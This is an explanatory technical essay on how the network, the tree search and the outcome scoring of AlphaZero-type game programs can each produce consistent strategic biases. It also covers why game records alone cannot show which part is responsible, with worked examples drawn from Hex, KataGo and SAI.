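# Locating the source of strategic biases in value networks, search procedures and utility definitions

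## How does an agent that combines a network with search choose a move?

DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without human games. Other developers have since built programs with the same design. Such a program chooses its moves using a neural network that judges positions, a search that looks ahead, and a rule that turns the result of a finished game into a number. Its play may also show a consistent bias, such as one towards safe moves or towards long, slow wins in games it has all but won. Any of the three parts can cause such a bias, and separating their effects requires a fairly exact understanding of how they work together in a single decision.

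### The three parts

Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the combination of look-ahead and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also combined the two. Plaat sorts programs by how the search selects moves to examine, how it carries evaluations back to the current position, and where the evaluations come from. Classical chess programs carry back the best result that each side can force and evaluate positions with handwritten rules, whereas AlphaZero-type programs carry back an average of evaluations from a trained network.

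What the network learns to estimate depends on how outcomes are scored (the utility). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, was scored only on wins and losses, so it maximised its probability of winning. AlphaZero maximises its expected score, so a certain draw is worth as much as an even chance of winning or losing. The scoring also included an easily overlooked rule that stopped chess and shogi games when they exceeded a maximum length and counted them as draws.

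The network takes a position $s$ and returns two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The list $\mathbf{p}$, called the policy prior, gives a probability for every legal move before any search. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) likens it to a first glance at the board. The number $v$, between −1 and +1, is an estimate of the expected score from the position. Researchers call the part of the network that produces $v$ a "value network" even when, as in AlphaZero, it shares most of its layers with the part that produces $\mathbf{p}$.

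The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible future positions one simulation at a time and keeps running averages of the results. The search budget is the number of simulations allowed for one decision, which programmers also count in "visits". AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training.

### One simulation from start to finish

The root of the search tree is the current position on the board. AlphaGo Zero, described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, stores four numbers for each move $a$ from each position $s$ in the tree: the visit count $N(s,a)$, the total value $W(s,a)$, the mean action value $Q(s,a)$ and the prior $P(s,a)$.

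**Selection.** At every position on its way down the tree, the simulation follows the move with the largest sum $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where

$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

This is the PUCT rule. $Q$ is the average evaluation of the simulations that have already passed through the move. $U$ is an exploration bonus that is proportional to the prior and shrinks as the move collects visits. The prior therefore largely determines where early simulations go, while $Q$ becomes the main influence after many visits. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ controls how long this shift takes.

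An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose 100 simulations have gone through three moves at the root, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1.5.

| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Mean value $Q$ | Bonus $U$ | $Q+U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0.60 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Sacrifice | 0.30 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Pawn push | 0.10 | 6 | −0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The search explores the sacrifice in its next simulation. The quiet move has a prior twice as high, but it has received most of the visits so far, and those visits have reduced its exploration bonus.

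Programs differ in details that the formula leaves open. AlphaGo Zero starts an unvisited move at $Q = 0$. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) treats it as a loss, with a value of −1, so a move with a low prior has to wait longer for its first visit. The same paper lets the exploration constant grow with the number of visits to the position:

$$c_{\text{puct}}(s) = \log\frac{\sum_a N(s,a) + 19652 + 1}{19652} + 2.5$$

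The exploration constant is about 2.54 after 800 visits, hardly more than at the start, but about 4.3 after 100,000. An experimenter who greatly increases the budget of such a program therefore also raises the exploration constant, perhaps without meaning to.

**Expansion and evaluation.** The simulation eventually reaches a leaf, a position that the tree has not yet expanded. The network evaluates the leaf once. Its move probabilities become the priors of the new branches, whose counts and values start at zero, and its value output $v$ becomes the result of the simulation. The program has examined nothing beyond this depth, called the search horizon, so $v$ stands in for everything that might follow. If the simulation instead reaches the end of a game, the rules supply the score and the value network is not used. Outcome scoring therefore affects the agent directly, through finished games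 inside the search, and indirectly, through what the value network has learned.

**Averaging.** The result then travels back along the path to the root. At each move on the path the program makes the update

$$N \leftarrow N + 1, \qquad W \leftarrow W + v, \qquad Q = \frac{W}{N}$$

with the sign of $v$ set for whichever player is to move, since a good result for one side is a bad one for the other. In the example, let the leaf below the sacrifice return +0.50. The sacrifice's total goes from 6.0 to 6.5, its visits from 24 to 25, and its $Q$ from 0.25 to 0.26. One very favourable evaluation has shifted the mean by a hundredth.

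Classical programs compute a minimax value, the result if both sides always pick their best reply, rather than an average. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better because stray errors in its evaluations tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the largest errors to the root. But averaging does not remove a systematic error, such as overrating every quiet position by the same small amount.

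### From visit counts to a move

One might expect the agent to play the move with the highest $Q$. It goes by visits instead. In the AlphaGo Zero paper the probability of playing move $a$ from the root $s_0$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s_0) = \frac{N(s_0,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s_0,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how much chance enters. Let the budget in the example run out after the last simulation, with 70, 25 and 6 visits. At $\tau = 1$ the agent plays the quiet move with a probability of 69%, the sacrifice with 25% and the pawn push with 6%. At $\tau = 0.5$ the quiet move rises to 88%. As $\tau$ approaches zero the agent always plays the most-visited move, here the quiet one, although the sacrifice has the higher $Q$ (0.26 against 0.20). With more simulations the sacrifice might well have overtaken it. Visit-count selection can thus produce leanings of its own, most plainly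 when the budget is small.

The temperature differs between training and matches. AlphaGo Zero's self-play games used $\tau = 1$ for the first 30 moves, for variety, and a temperature close to zero afterwards. AlphaZero chose moves in proportion to visits in training and took the most-visited move in evaluation. Both programs also mixed random noise into the priors at the root during self-play, with a weight of 25% in AlphaGo Zero, so that the search could try any move. Move counts from training games therefore include some moves that were played by chance.

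After playing a move, AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of the search tree below that move, including the visit counts and average values, and starts the next search from there. A decision can therefore rest on more simulations than the nominal budget for one search.

### What the two outputs learn from

Training sets the network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from their targets. For one position it is

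$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the value output $v$ with $z$, the scored result of the game in which the position occurred. The second compares the prior $\mathbf{p}$ with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the move probabilities computed from the search's visit counts. The third keeps the weights small (its $c$ is unrelated to $c_{\text{puct}}$). The updated network then guides the next round of self-play, whose searches and results become the next targets. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that follows AlphaZero's method, trains its two outputs on the same two kinds of target (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*).

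The value output learns from scored results, and the policy output learns from visit counts. This difference causes much of the difficulty in tracing a preference to its source. A new scoring rule changes the value output's target immediately, but it affects the policy only through searches guided by the new scores and values. If the search settings change instead, the policy's target changes immediately, and the value output changes only through the games the altered agent then plays.

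The targets also differ in number. Each position in a game has its own search and so its own $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, while all positions in the game share one result. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that this scarcity of independent results can slow the training of the value output. The policy's targets have a different weakness. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) observes that if the search uses so little computation that it mostly repeats the network's initial preference, it may yield many positions but little new information about which moves are good.

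*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) points out that the training loss has one term for policy error and one for value error, but no constraint that keeps the two outputs consistent. The policy can put most of its probability on a winning move while the value output predicts defeat from the same position. "The network prefers safe moves" is therefore an incomplete diagnosis, because the policy may favour those moves, the value output may overrate the positions they lead to, or both.

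The size of the scores matters too. The AlphaGo Zero paper weights the value and policy terms equally on the grounds that results are always +1 or −1. If a new scoring rule runs from −10 to +10, the squared error grows by up to a hundred times, and in the PUCT rule $Q$ dominates an exploration bonus tuned for the old range. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* adjusts its exploration constant to account for a wider range of values.

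### A preference is a rate, not a move

A strategic preference, or strategic bias, is a repeated tendency to choose one kind of option over another, and its measure is a rate over many comparable positions. Take $n$ positions, each of which offers both kinds of option, and let $a_i$ be the agent's move in the $i$-th. The rate for options of kind $K$ is

$$r_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in K]$$

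where the bracket counts 1 if the move belongs to $K$ and 0 if it does not. The rate means something only against a reference, such as the rate of another agent, of the same agent with one part changed, or of an even split.

A mistake, unlike a bias, is a single move that gives away part of the result obtainable with best play. An agent can blunder once without any tendency to blunder in that way, and it can have a strong preference that never loses it a point, as when two moves both win and it always takes the quieter one. In a small sample, a preference is hard to tell from chance. A player who chooses between safe and risky moves by tossing a coin will pick the safe one at least 7 times in about 17% of runs of 10 choices. Luck is no longer a serious explanation for 85 safe choices out of 100, provided the 100 positions are different. With a fixed search budget and near-zero temperature,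 the agent is close to deterministic, so replaying one position a hundred times gives only one observation.

This definition depends heavily on the word "comparable". *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a work on chess-playing language models, notes that style cannot show in a forced position with a single correct move. A test set full of endgames in which only quiet moves hold the draw would make any competent player look timid. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly calls for comparing whole distributions of decisions in video games, and for filtering out noise and anything produced by the environment rather than the player.

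In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) describe a usable test method for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They generated 100 boards for each strategic concept by placing a known pattern of stones in varying positions, connecting it to the edges so that the outcome depended on it, and adding random stones to make the position valid. They then recorded how often the agent passed the tests with the full search and with the policy output alone. These tests measure skill because each has a right answer, but the same method works for preferences if both kinds of option lead to equally good results.

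### Why the source decides the remedy

Correcting a fault in the scoring requires a new objective. If stalemate counts as a draw, an agent that avoids stalemating a beaten opponent is doing what its score rewards, and neither a deeper search nor a better-trained network would change that. Tomašev and colleagues studied altered rules of chess, including a variant in which forcing stalemate wins. They trained AlphaZero from scratch for each variant, because a network trained on results under the old rules estimates scores under those rules.

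A fault in the search requires new settings, such as a larger search budget, a different $c_{\text{puct}}$ or a different rule for picking the final move. This is usually the easiest repair because it only involves changing a setting and running the agent again.

If the fault lies in the network, it can be repaired with new training or new data. Grupen and colleagues propose both. They alter self-play so that it sometimes chooses moves by the value output, to encourage agreement between the policy and value outputs, and they add mirrored, rotated or colour-swapped copies of positions that the value output evaluates inconsistently. Before retraining, it helps to check whether the network failed to learn its target or accurately learned a bad one. Sandmann and colleagues tested this in Leela by asking which move the policy's training target, the visit counts of a search, would favour. If the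 target favours the right move and the network's output does not, the objective is sound and the network is at fault.

A wrong diagnosis can waste a lot of computation. DeepMind's chess run used 44 million self-play games, generated on 5,000 specialised processors. Retraining on that scale to remove a habit would be a waste if the temperature caused it. If the scoring rule caused it, retraining under the same rule would probably bring the habit back.

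The sources also differ in how long a preference lasts. One that depends on search settings may vanish when they change, and it may also appear unexpectedly when someone runs the agent on slower hardware with fewer simulations per move. A preference stored in the weights may persist through such changes and carry over to any other program that uses the network. Training can store a preference there even if it began as an effect of the search. Search can also mask faults in the network. Grupen and colleagues stress that an agent may play perfectly with search switched on while its value output is badly wrong. More search then hides the preference without removing it, and it can return wherever the same network plays with little or no search.

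## Why can moves alone not show where a preference comes from?

Anyone who has only an agent's game records knows which moves it chose and has to infer the scoring, network and search behind them. Write the agent's choice in position $s$ as

$$a = D(s;\, u, f_\theta, \sigma)$$

where $u$ is the outcome scoring, $f_\theta$ the network and $\sigma$ the search settings, including the rule for picking the final move. The records supply $s$ and $a$. Even a complete list of the agent's choices in every possible position would leave three unknowns on the right, and a change in one can make up for a change in another.

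### One policy, many explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's objective from its behaviour, has a version of this problem with two unknowns. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy here means a complete rule of behaviour, not the network's prior. The observed policy is $\pi = p(R)$. They write about humans, whose planning biases nobody can fully specify, but the argument also applies to programs. In an AlphaZero-type agent, the planner would include both the network and the search.

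They assume that the observer already knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly, so watching for longer adds nothing. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any objective unless the planner is restricted in some way.

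A planner that ignores its objective looks absurd, and a rule favouring simple explanations ought to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that such a rule does the opposite. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question, and they construct three degenerate explanations:

- The planner always follows $\pi$, and the reward is zero everywhere.
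- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate $\pi$, so it cannot be much shorter than $\pi$. The degenerate explanations consist of $\pi$ and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum length. For a cautious chess program, the first would place the caution entirely in the machinery, and the second would place it entirely in an objective that rewards each safe move separately.

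Another explanation, about as complex as the true one, reverses both the agent's goal and how it chooses moves. An agent that tries to win and chooses well plays identically to one that tries to lose and always picks the worst move for losing.

Given a reasonable choice of programming language, it can be proved that the degenerate and reversed explanations exist. The claim that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to the number and variety of human biases. Their argument has less force for a program whose scoring rule takes up one line of code. But the existence of the other explanations is enough to block an inference from moves to their source. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey, makes the more general point that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover an agent's goal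 and its model of the world together from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about the agent's goals or rationality that cannot be inferred from observation. The developers of a game program already know some of what an outsider with a file of games would have to assume, because they wrote the scoring rule.

### Changes to the objective that leave play unchanged

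Suppose the planner is known and perfect. Behaviour still leaves the objective partly open. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to a reward function preserve the optimal policy. One is familiar from utility theory: multiply every reward by the same positive number, or add a constant to every final score. The other adds a bonus to each step from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, of the form

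$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, as long as it assigns zero to the end of the game. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1, but in the board games here it is 1.

An invented chess example shows why the bonus is harmless. Let $\Phi$ be 0.01 for each point of material that the program is ahead. Winning a queen, worth nine points, immediately adds 0.09 to the program's reward, and losing one subtracts 0.09. $\Phi$ drops to zero when the game ends, so the final bonus cancels the value of any material lead the program still has. The bonuses over a whole game therefore add up to $-\Phi$ of the starting position, whichever moves are played. The best moves are the same with and without the bonus, even though it rewards each gain of material.

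Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out the general proof. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the exact value of a move with best play afterwards (not a search average). It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation, gives the same equation for the reward $R + F$, with every $Q^*(s,a)$ replaced by $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The values of all moves from a given position shift by the same amount, so the ranking of those moves doesn't change.

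Other forms of bonus do not have this guarantee. Klassen gives the example of a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A potential-based bonus would have penalised it for riding away.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learners that keep a running value estimate for each action. One receives potential-based bonuses. The other receives none, but its initial estimates already include the potential. The paper proves that the two make the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad class of ways of choosing actions, their behaviour is indistinguishable. In those cases, even a record of every move they made in training would not show which learner had the altered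 objective and which had the altered starting estimates.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how far the ambiguity extends. For an agent that takes every optimal action with some probability, a second reward function $R_2$ fits as well as the true one exactly when some function $\Psi$ satisfies

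$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that are optimal under the true reward. In other words, one can assign new values to all the positions at will, then set the rewards so that the best moves just reach those values and the others fall short by any margin. Perfect play reveals which moves are best and nothing about how much better they are.

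An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. If the probability of each action rises exponentially with its value (Boltzmann rationality), the frequencies of the mistakes show how much the actions differ in value. Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of ambiguity then remain: potential-based bonuses, and shifts of reward between the possible results of one action that leave its average unchanged. This result requires the mistakes to follow that exact pattern. At a temperature of 1, an AlphaZero-type agent sometimes plays its second choice, but how often it does so depends on visit counts, which mix values with priors. Using these frequencies to infer differences in value would attribute part of the search's behaviour to the objective.

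The invariance results also concern optimal behaviour, which a small search does not achieve. Multiplying all scores by ten does not change the optimal moves, but it can change how an agent using PUCT plays. Any such change must come from the search, because the new scores rank all results, and all gambles between them, the same way the old ones did.

### What can more observation recover?

An observer who can choose the situations an agent faces learns more than one who can only watch the games it happens to play. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the scale of the rewards, from ambiguity caused by observing too few situations. A learner who can present any environment needs only a small number of them to eliminate the second kind. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*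 (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows a similar result for agents whose objective includes a bonus for varied behaviour. An observer can recover such an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it pursue that reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

Both results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its objective into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises when the observer doesn't know this, and they stress that observing the agent in more environments need not solve it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists what behavioural experiments need to identify a goal even in principle: full observability, an agent that maximises its utility optimally, perfect generalisation to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. A program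 limited to 50 simulations a move does not maximise its utility optimally, and a trained network can easily fail to generalise perfectly.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a wrong model of the decision procedure as a separate danger from ambiguity about the reward. Ambiguity leaves the observer with several candidate rewards, whereas a wrong model may lead the observer to settle confidently on a false one. For example, someone who assumes that a chess program always plays the move it values most will mistake a habit caused by its search settings for a preference.

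However, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) inferred search budgets from moves in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. They generated routes through five-exit mazes using artificial agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, then estimated the exits' rewards and the agents' budgets together. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next actions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, which treats a shallow search as random error. In human chess, with MCTS as the assumed procedure, the method's predictions were at least as good as the Boltzmann model's.

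So moves can carry information about the search, but in the maze experiment the fitted model had the same form as the agents that produced the data, including how they valued positions. Even then, Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to the inferred rewards, not to the budgets. *Math for AI safety* describes a complementary result, in which an observer who knows the agent's utility recovers its causal model of the environment from its choices under many interventions, if those choices are close to optimal. In each case the observer assumes one unknown to infer another.

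### What does access to the parts add?

An auditor who has the program can replace one part, hold the others constant, and run the agent again on the same positions, so they do not have to assume that the other parts are constant.

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem explains formally why this yields more than watching. It states that observations of an undisturbed system do not in general determine what the system would do under an intervention. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies the theorem to agents with a small medical example. A system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. In the data, the first treatment succeeds in 40% of cases and the second in 60%. The paper constructs two internal models that both reproduce the data exactly, including how often each combination of blood pressure and success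 occurs. If the patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, the second treatment is better under one model, at 80% against 20%, while the first is better under the other, at 80% against 40%. The system's choice would therefore depend on which model it has, and its earlier decisions do not show which one that is.

The intervention on patients leaves the system unchanged, whereas a swap experiment changes the agent. The same logic applies if the agent's parts are treated as the variables. Two agents can choose the same move in every position but choose differently once someone replaces the network in both.

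Even access to a program's internals does not fully settle where its preferences come from. The blog post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent: its inputs and outputs, its algorithm, and a version of the algorithm with labels for what each module does, such as "beliefs" or "preferences". Many algorithms fit the same inputs and outputs, and several sets of labels fit the same algorithm. The developers' labels for an AlphaZero-type program are reliable about how each part was trained and where its output goes, but less reliable about preferences. For example, a policy prior of 0.8 on safe moves can act like an objective when the search is short, even though nobody would label it as one.

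*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goals objectively, from behaviour or from a system's internals, because every such measure only expresses how well some formal model fits the system. This is a serious objection to the claim that an agent "really wants" safety, but a much weaker one to the claim that an agent picks the safe move in 85 of 100 positions with one setting and in 50 with another. A swap experiment needs only the second kind of claim, although calling the result a fault in the network or the scoring still involves some interpretation.

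### A safe move, a sharp move and three explanations

A constructed example shows which explanations swaps can tell apart. An agent with a budget of 50 simulations chooses a safe move, S, over a sharp move, H. It plays the move its search visits most, and scores +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The game involves dice, so all three results remain possible after either move, even with perfect play. S wins 50% of the time, draws 40% and loses 10%, so it is worth 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, which the network estimates correctly. Any of three accounts of H would lead the agent to choose S.

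| Explanation | Priors for S and H | Network's estimate for H (win/draw/loss, %) | Estimated value of H | True value of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: scoring | 0.5 and 0.5 | 66/6/28 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| B: network | 0.5 and 0.5 | 66/6/28 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| C: search | 0.8 and 0.2 | 68/6/26 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In A, choosing S is correct under the agent's own scoring, because H wins more often but also loses more often, and a draw counts as halfway between a win and a loss. In B, the agent would prefer H if its network evaluated H correctly. In C, the network correctly rates H as the better move, but the priors direct most of the 50 simulations to S.

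The auditor tries three changes, one at a time. In the first, a draw scores −0.2 instead of 0. In the second, the system plays the move with the highest $Q$ instead of the one with the most visits. In the third, exact values replace the network's value estimates, while the priors stay the same.

| Swap | A: scoring | B: network | C: search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | S | S | S |
| Draws scored at −0.2 | H | H | S |
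| Highest $Q$ played | S | S | H |
| Exact evaluation | S | H | S |

With draws at −0.2, S falls to 0.50 − 0.08 − 0.10 = 0.32. In A and B, H falls only to 0.66 − 0.012 − 0.28 = 0.368 and overtakes S. In C, H's lead grows from 0.02 to 0.088, but the priors still keep S ahead on visits (about 36 to 14 if the exploration constant is 1.5). Rescoring draws this way requires a network that estimates win, draw and loss probabilities separately. A single output of 0.40 could stand for 50/40/10 or 70/0/30, and a new draw score changes only the first. The calculation also holds the probabilities fixed, although an agent that dislikes draws would play the rest of the game differently, which would change them.

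Rescoring cannot separate A from B. The agent has the same estimates and priors in both, so any swap that only reprocesses those numbers gives the same answer for both. Playing the highest-$Q$ move fails for the same reason. Exact evaluation separates them because it uses the true value of H, which the agent never had.

An auditor who tried only the new draw score would see the preference for the safe move disappear, which would show that the choice is sensitive to the scoring but not that the scoring caused the preference. S and H are so close in value, and differ so much in how often they draw, that any draw score below about −0.06 reverses the choice in A and B. In B, the new score even produces the right move, but the network still undervalues H by 0.12 and may misjudge similar moves elsewhere. In A, whether the scoring is at fault depends on what the designers wanted. If they meant a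 draw to count as halfway between a win and a loss, S is the best move and nothing needs to be fixed.

Explanation B holds only if the network undervalues the positions after H at every depth that the 50 simulations reach. Suppose it misjudged only the position immediately after H and was right about everything further down. The first simulation through H would return 0.38 and the second 0.50, for an average of 0.44, which is already above the value of S. The search would correct for the network's error, and the agent would play H.

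Real agents can also have more than one of these causes at once. An agent with both B's network error and C's priors would still play S after any one of the three swaps. To see H, the auditor would have to combine highest-$Q$ selection with either exact evaluation or the new draw score.

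## Which preferences come from how outcomes are scored?

An agent that has nearly won a game often plays in a way that looks careless, giving up points it could have kept or taking a long route to victory when a shorter one is open. If every win scores +1, the agent loses nothing by this, because a narrow win after 300 moves is worth as much as a crushing one after 100. This scoring gives the agent no reason to prefer one win over another, so if it does favour large or fast wins, something other than the scoring must be the cause.

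### Slow wins in Hex

Lovering and colleagues saw this indifference to the speed of a win when they tested whether their Hex agent could use known patterns of stones. The agent received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discount or other reward for finishing sooner. When a test board left several ways to win, the agent sometimes failed the test only because it won by a longer route.

On one Hex board in the paper, Black can complete the winning chain immediately or play a cell that guarantees completing it a turn later. In most of 100 searches from this position, the agent gave the slower move the higher probability. MoHex, an older Hex program, takes the immediate win because its developers hard-coded that choice. On another board, Black is certain to win and six moves make progress. In 49 of 100 games played from there, the agent used more moves than it needed. According to the paper's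 text, every Black move on this board has an estimated value above 0.99, though a caption says only that most exceed 0.98.

Those values are good evidence that the network recognised the win. Hex has no draws, so a value of 0.99 on a scale from −1 to +1 means a 99.5% chance of winning. A network that failed to recognise the winning pattern would undervalue the position or the moves that complete it, but this network correctly rated all the moves as wins. Their values differed by at most 0.01, which gave the search very little basis for choosing between them.

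The design of the main tests supports this reading. Lovering and colleagues arranged the boards so that the opponent was also about to win, and the agent could avoid defeat only by using the pattern. The agent passed more of these tests than of those where slower wins were also possible, and by the end of training it could use every winning pattern they tried. Both kinds of test used the same network and search, but in the main tests a detour would lose the game.

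This shows that the network represents who will win. It may still not represent how soon, which its value output was never trained to predict. The agent also played useless moves in about 25% of the tests that involved "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. Classifiers trained on the network's internal activity were worse at detecting these cells than the winning patterns. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent may neglect dead cells because wasting a move on one does not change the outcome. If so, the network does have a gap in its knowledge, and training did not correct it because the scoring does not penalize these wasted moves.

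Indifference also doesn't explain why the agent chose the slower move in most runs, since random choice would have led to it in only about half. When the values are nearly equal, visits mostly follow the policy prior, so the preference for the slower move comes from the network and the search, and the scoring explains only why that preference wasn't corrected.

Similar moves appear in Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that commentators called "slack" (move 167 of 211). If a slack move keeps the win, it is a mistake only for a player who cares about the margin of victory.

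### KataGo's bonus for points

One way to make a program care is to add the margin to its score. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, a program that learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does but also tries to win by more points. Wu wanted it to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. In Go, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White, who moves second, receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. If $x$ is KataGo's final margin, its utility is

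$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\, f\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right), \qquad f(t) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(t)$$

The first term is the usual +1 or −1. In the second term, $b$ is the width of the board, $x_0$ is the margin at which the curve is steepest, and $c$ sets how much points matter. Wu used $c = 0.5$ for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that.

Since $f$ always lies between −1 and 1, the points term changes the utility by at most 0.4. Any win is worth more than 0.6 and any loss less than −0.6, so KataGo never prefers a certain loss to a certain win. But it will accept a somewhat lower chance of winning in exchange for more points. On a 19×19 board, finishing 10 points above $x_0$ adds 0.12 to the utility, as much as raising the probability of winning by about 6 percentage points. Finishing 40 points above $x_0$ adds only as much as raising that probability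 by about 14 percentage points. Wu chose a curve that flattens so that the program would not pursue large but unlikely gains or try to avoid large but unlikely losses.

Because the curve flattens, if $x_0$ stayed at zero, an extra point at a lead of 40 would count for less than a fifth of an extra point in an even game, and a program that far ahead would again be indifferent to extra points. KataGo therefore re-centres the curve at the start of every search by setting $x_0$ to the margin the network expects from the current position.

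Re-centring changes KataGo's utility during a game. For example, if the search starts from an expected margin of zero, the points term is slightly higher for a certain win by 10 points (0.123) than for an even chance of winning by 0.5 or by 25 (0.121). If the search starts from an expected margin of 10, the gamble scores higher, at 0.026 against 0. The scoring rule alone can therefore make KataGo take more risks after gaining a lead, though an auditor who saw this change might blame the network.

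KataGo builds a preference for points into its scoring, but Wu does not measure how much this changes the program's play. He compared the main run with shorter training runs that each left something out, but none of them removed only the points term.

### SAI applies different scoring to the same network

SAI, another Go program, provides that comparison. Its developers based it on Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, replaced the single value output with two numbers that describe how the chance of winning depends on bonus points. For the player to move in position $s$, with $x$ extra points, the chance is

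$$\rho_s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_s(\alpha_s + k_s + x)}}$$

The network outputs $\alpha_s$, the expected difference in points on the board, and $\beta_s$, which is larger when the result is more settled. The komi, $k_s$, is positive for White and negative for Black. Setting $x = -10$ gives the chance of still winning after giving up 10 points.

The curve shows this indifference. Suppose SAI's predicted winning margin is 20 points and $\beta$ is 0.5, which gives it a 99.995% chance of winning. A careless move that loses 5 points lowers this to 99.94%, a change that would hardly affect a search. If the program instead evaluates the position with a 20-point handicap against itself, its chance is 50%, and the same move lowers it to about 8%.

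SAI uses this to define a family of scoring rules with two settings, $\lambda$ and $\mu$, where $0 \le \mu \le \lambda \le 1$. Each setting, written $\eta$ below, corresponds to an imaginary bonus or handicap $x_\eta$ that moves the program's current chance of winning, $\rho_s(0)$, part of the way towards 50%:

$$\rho_s(x_\eta) = 0.5\,\eta + (1 - \eta)\,\rho_s(0)$$

The value of a later position is its average chance of winning over the range from $x_\mu$ to $x_\lambda$. SAI maximises its ordinary chance of winning when $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both 0, but treats the position as even and tries to win every point when both are 1. The range is taken from a position earlier in the search because, if each later position set its own, a move that lost the lead would also earn an imaginary bonus, which would hide part of the damage.

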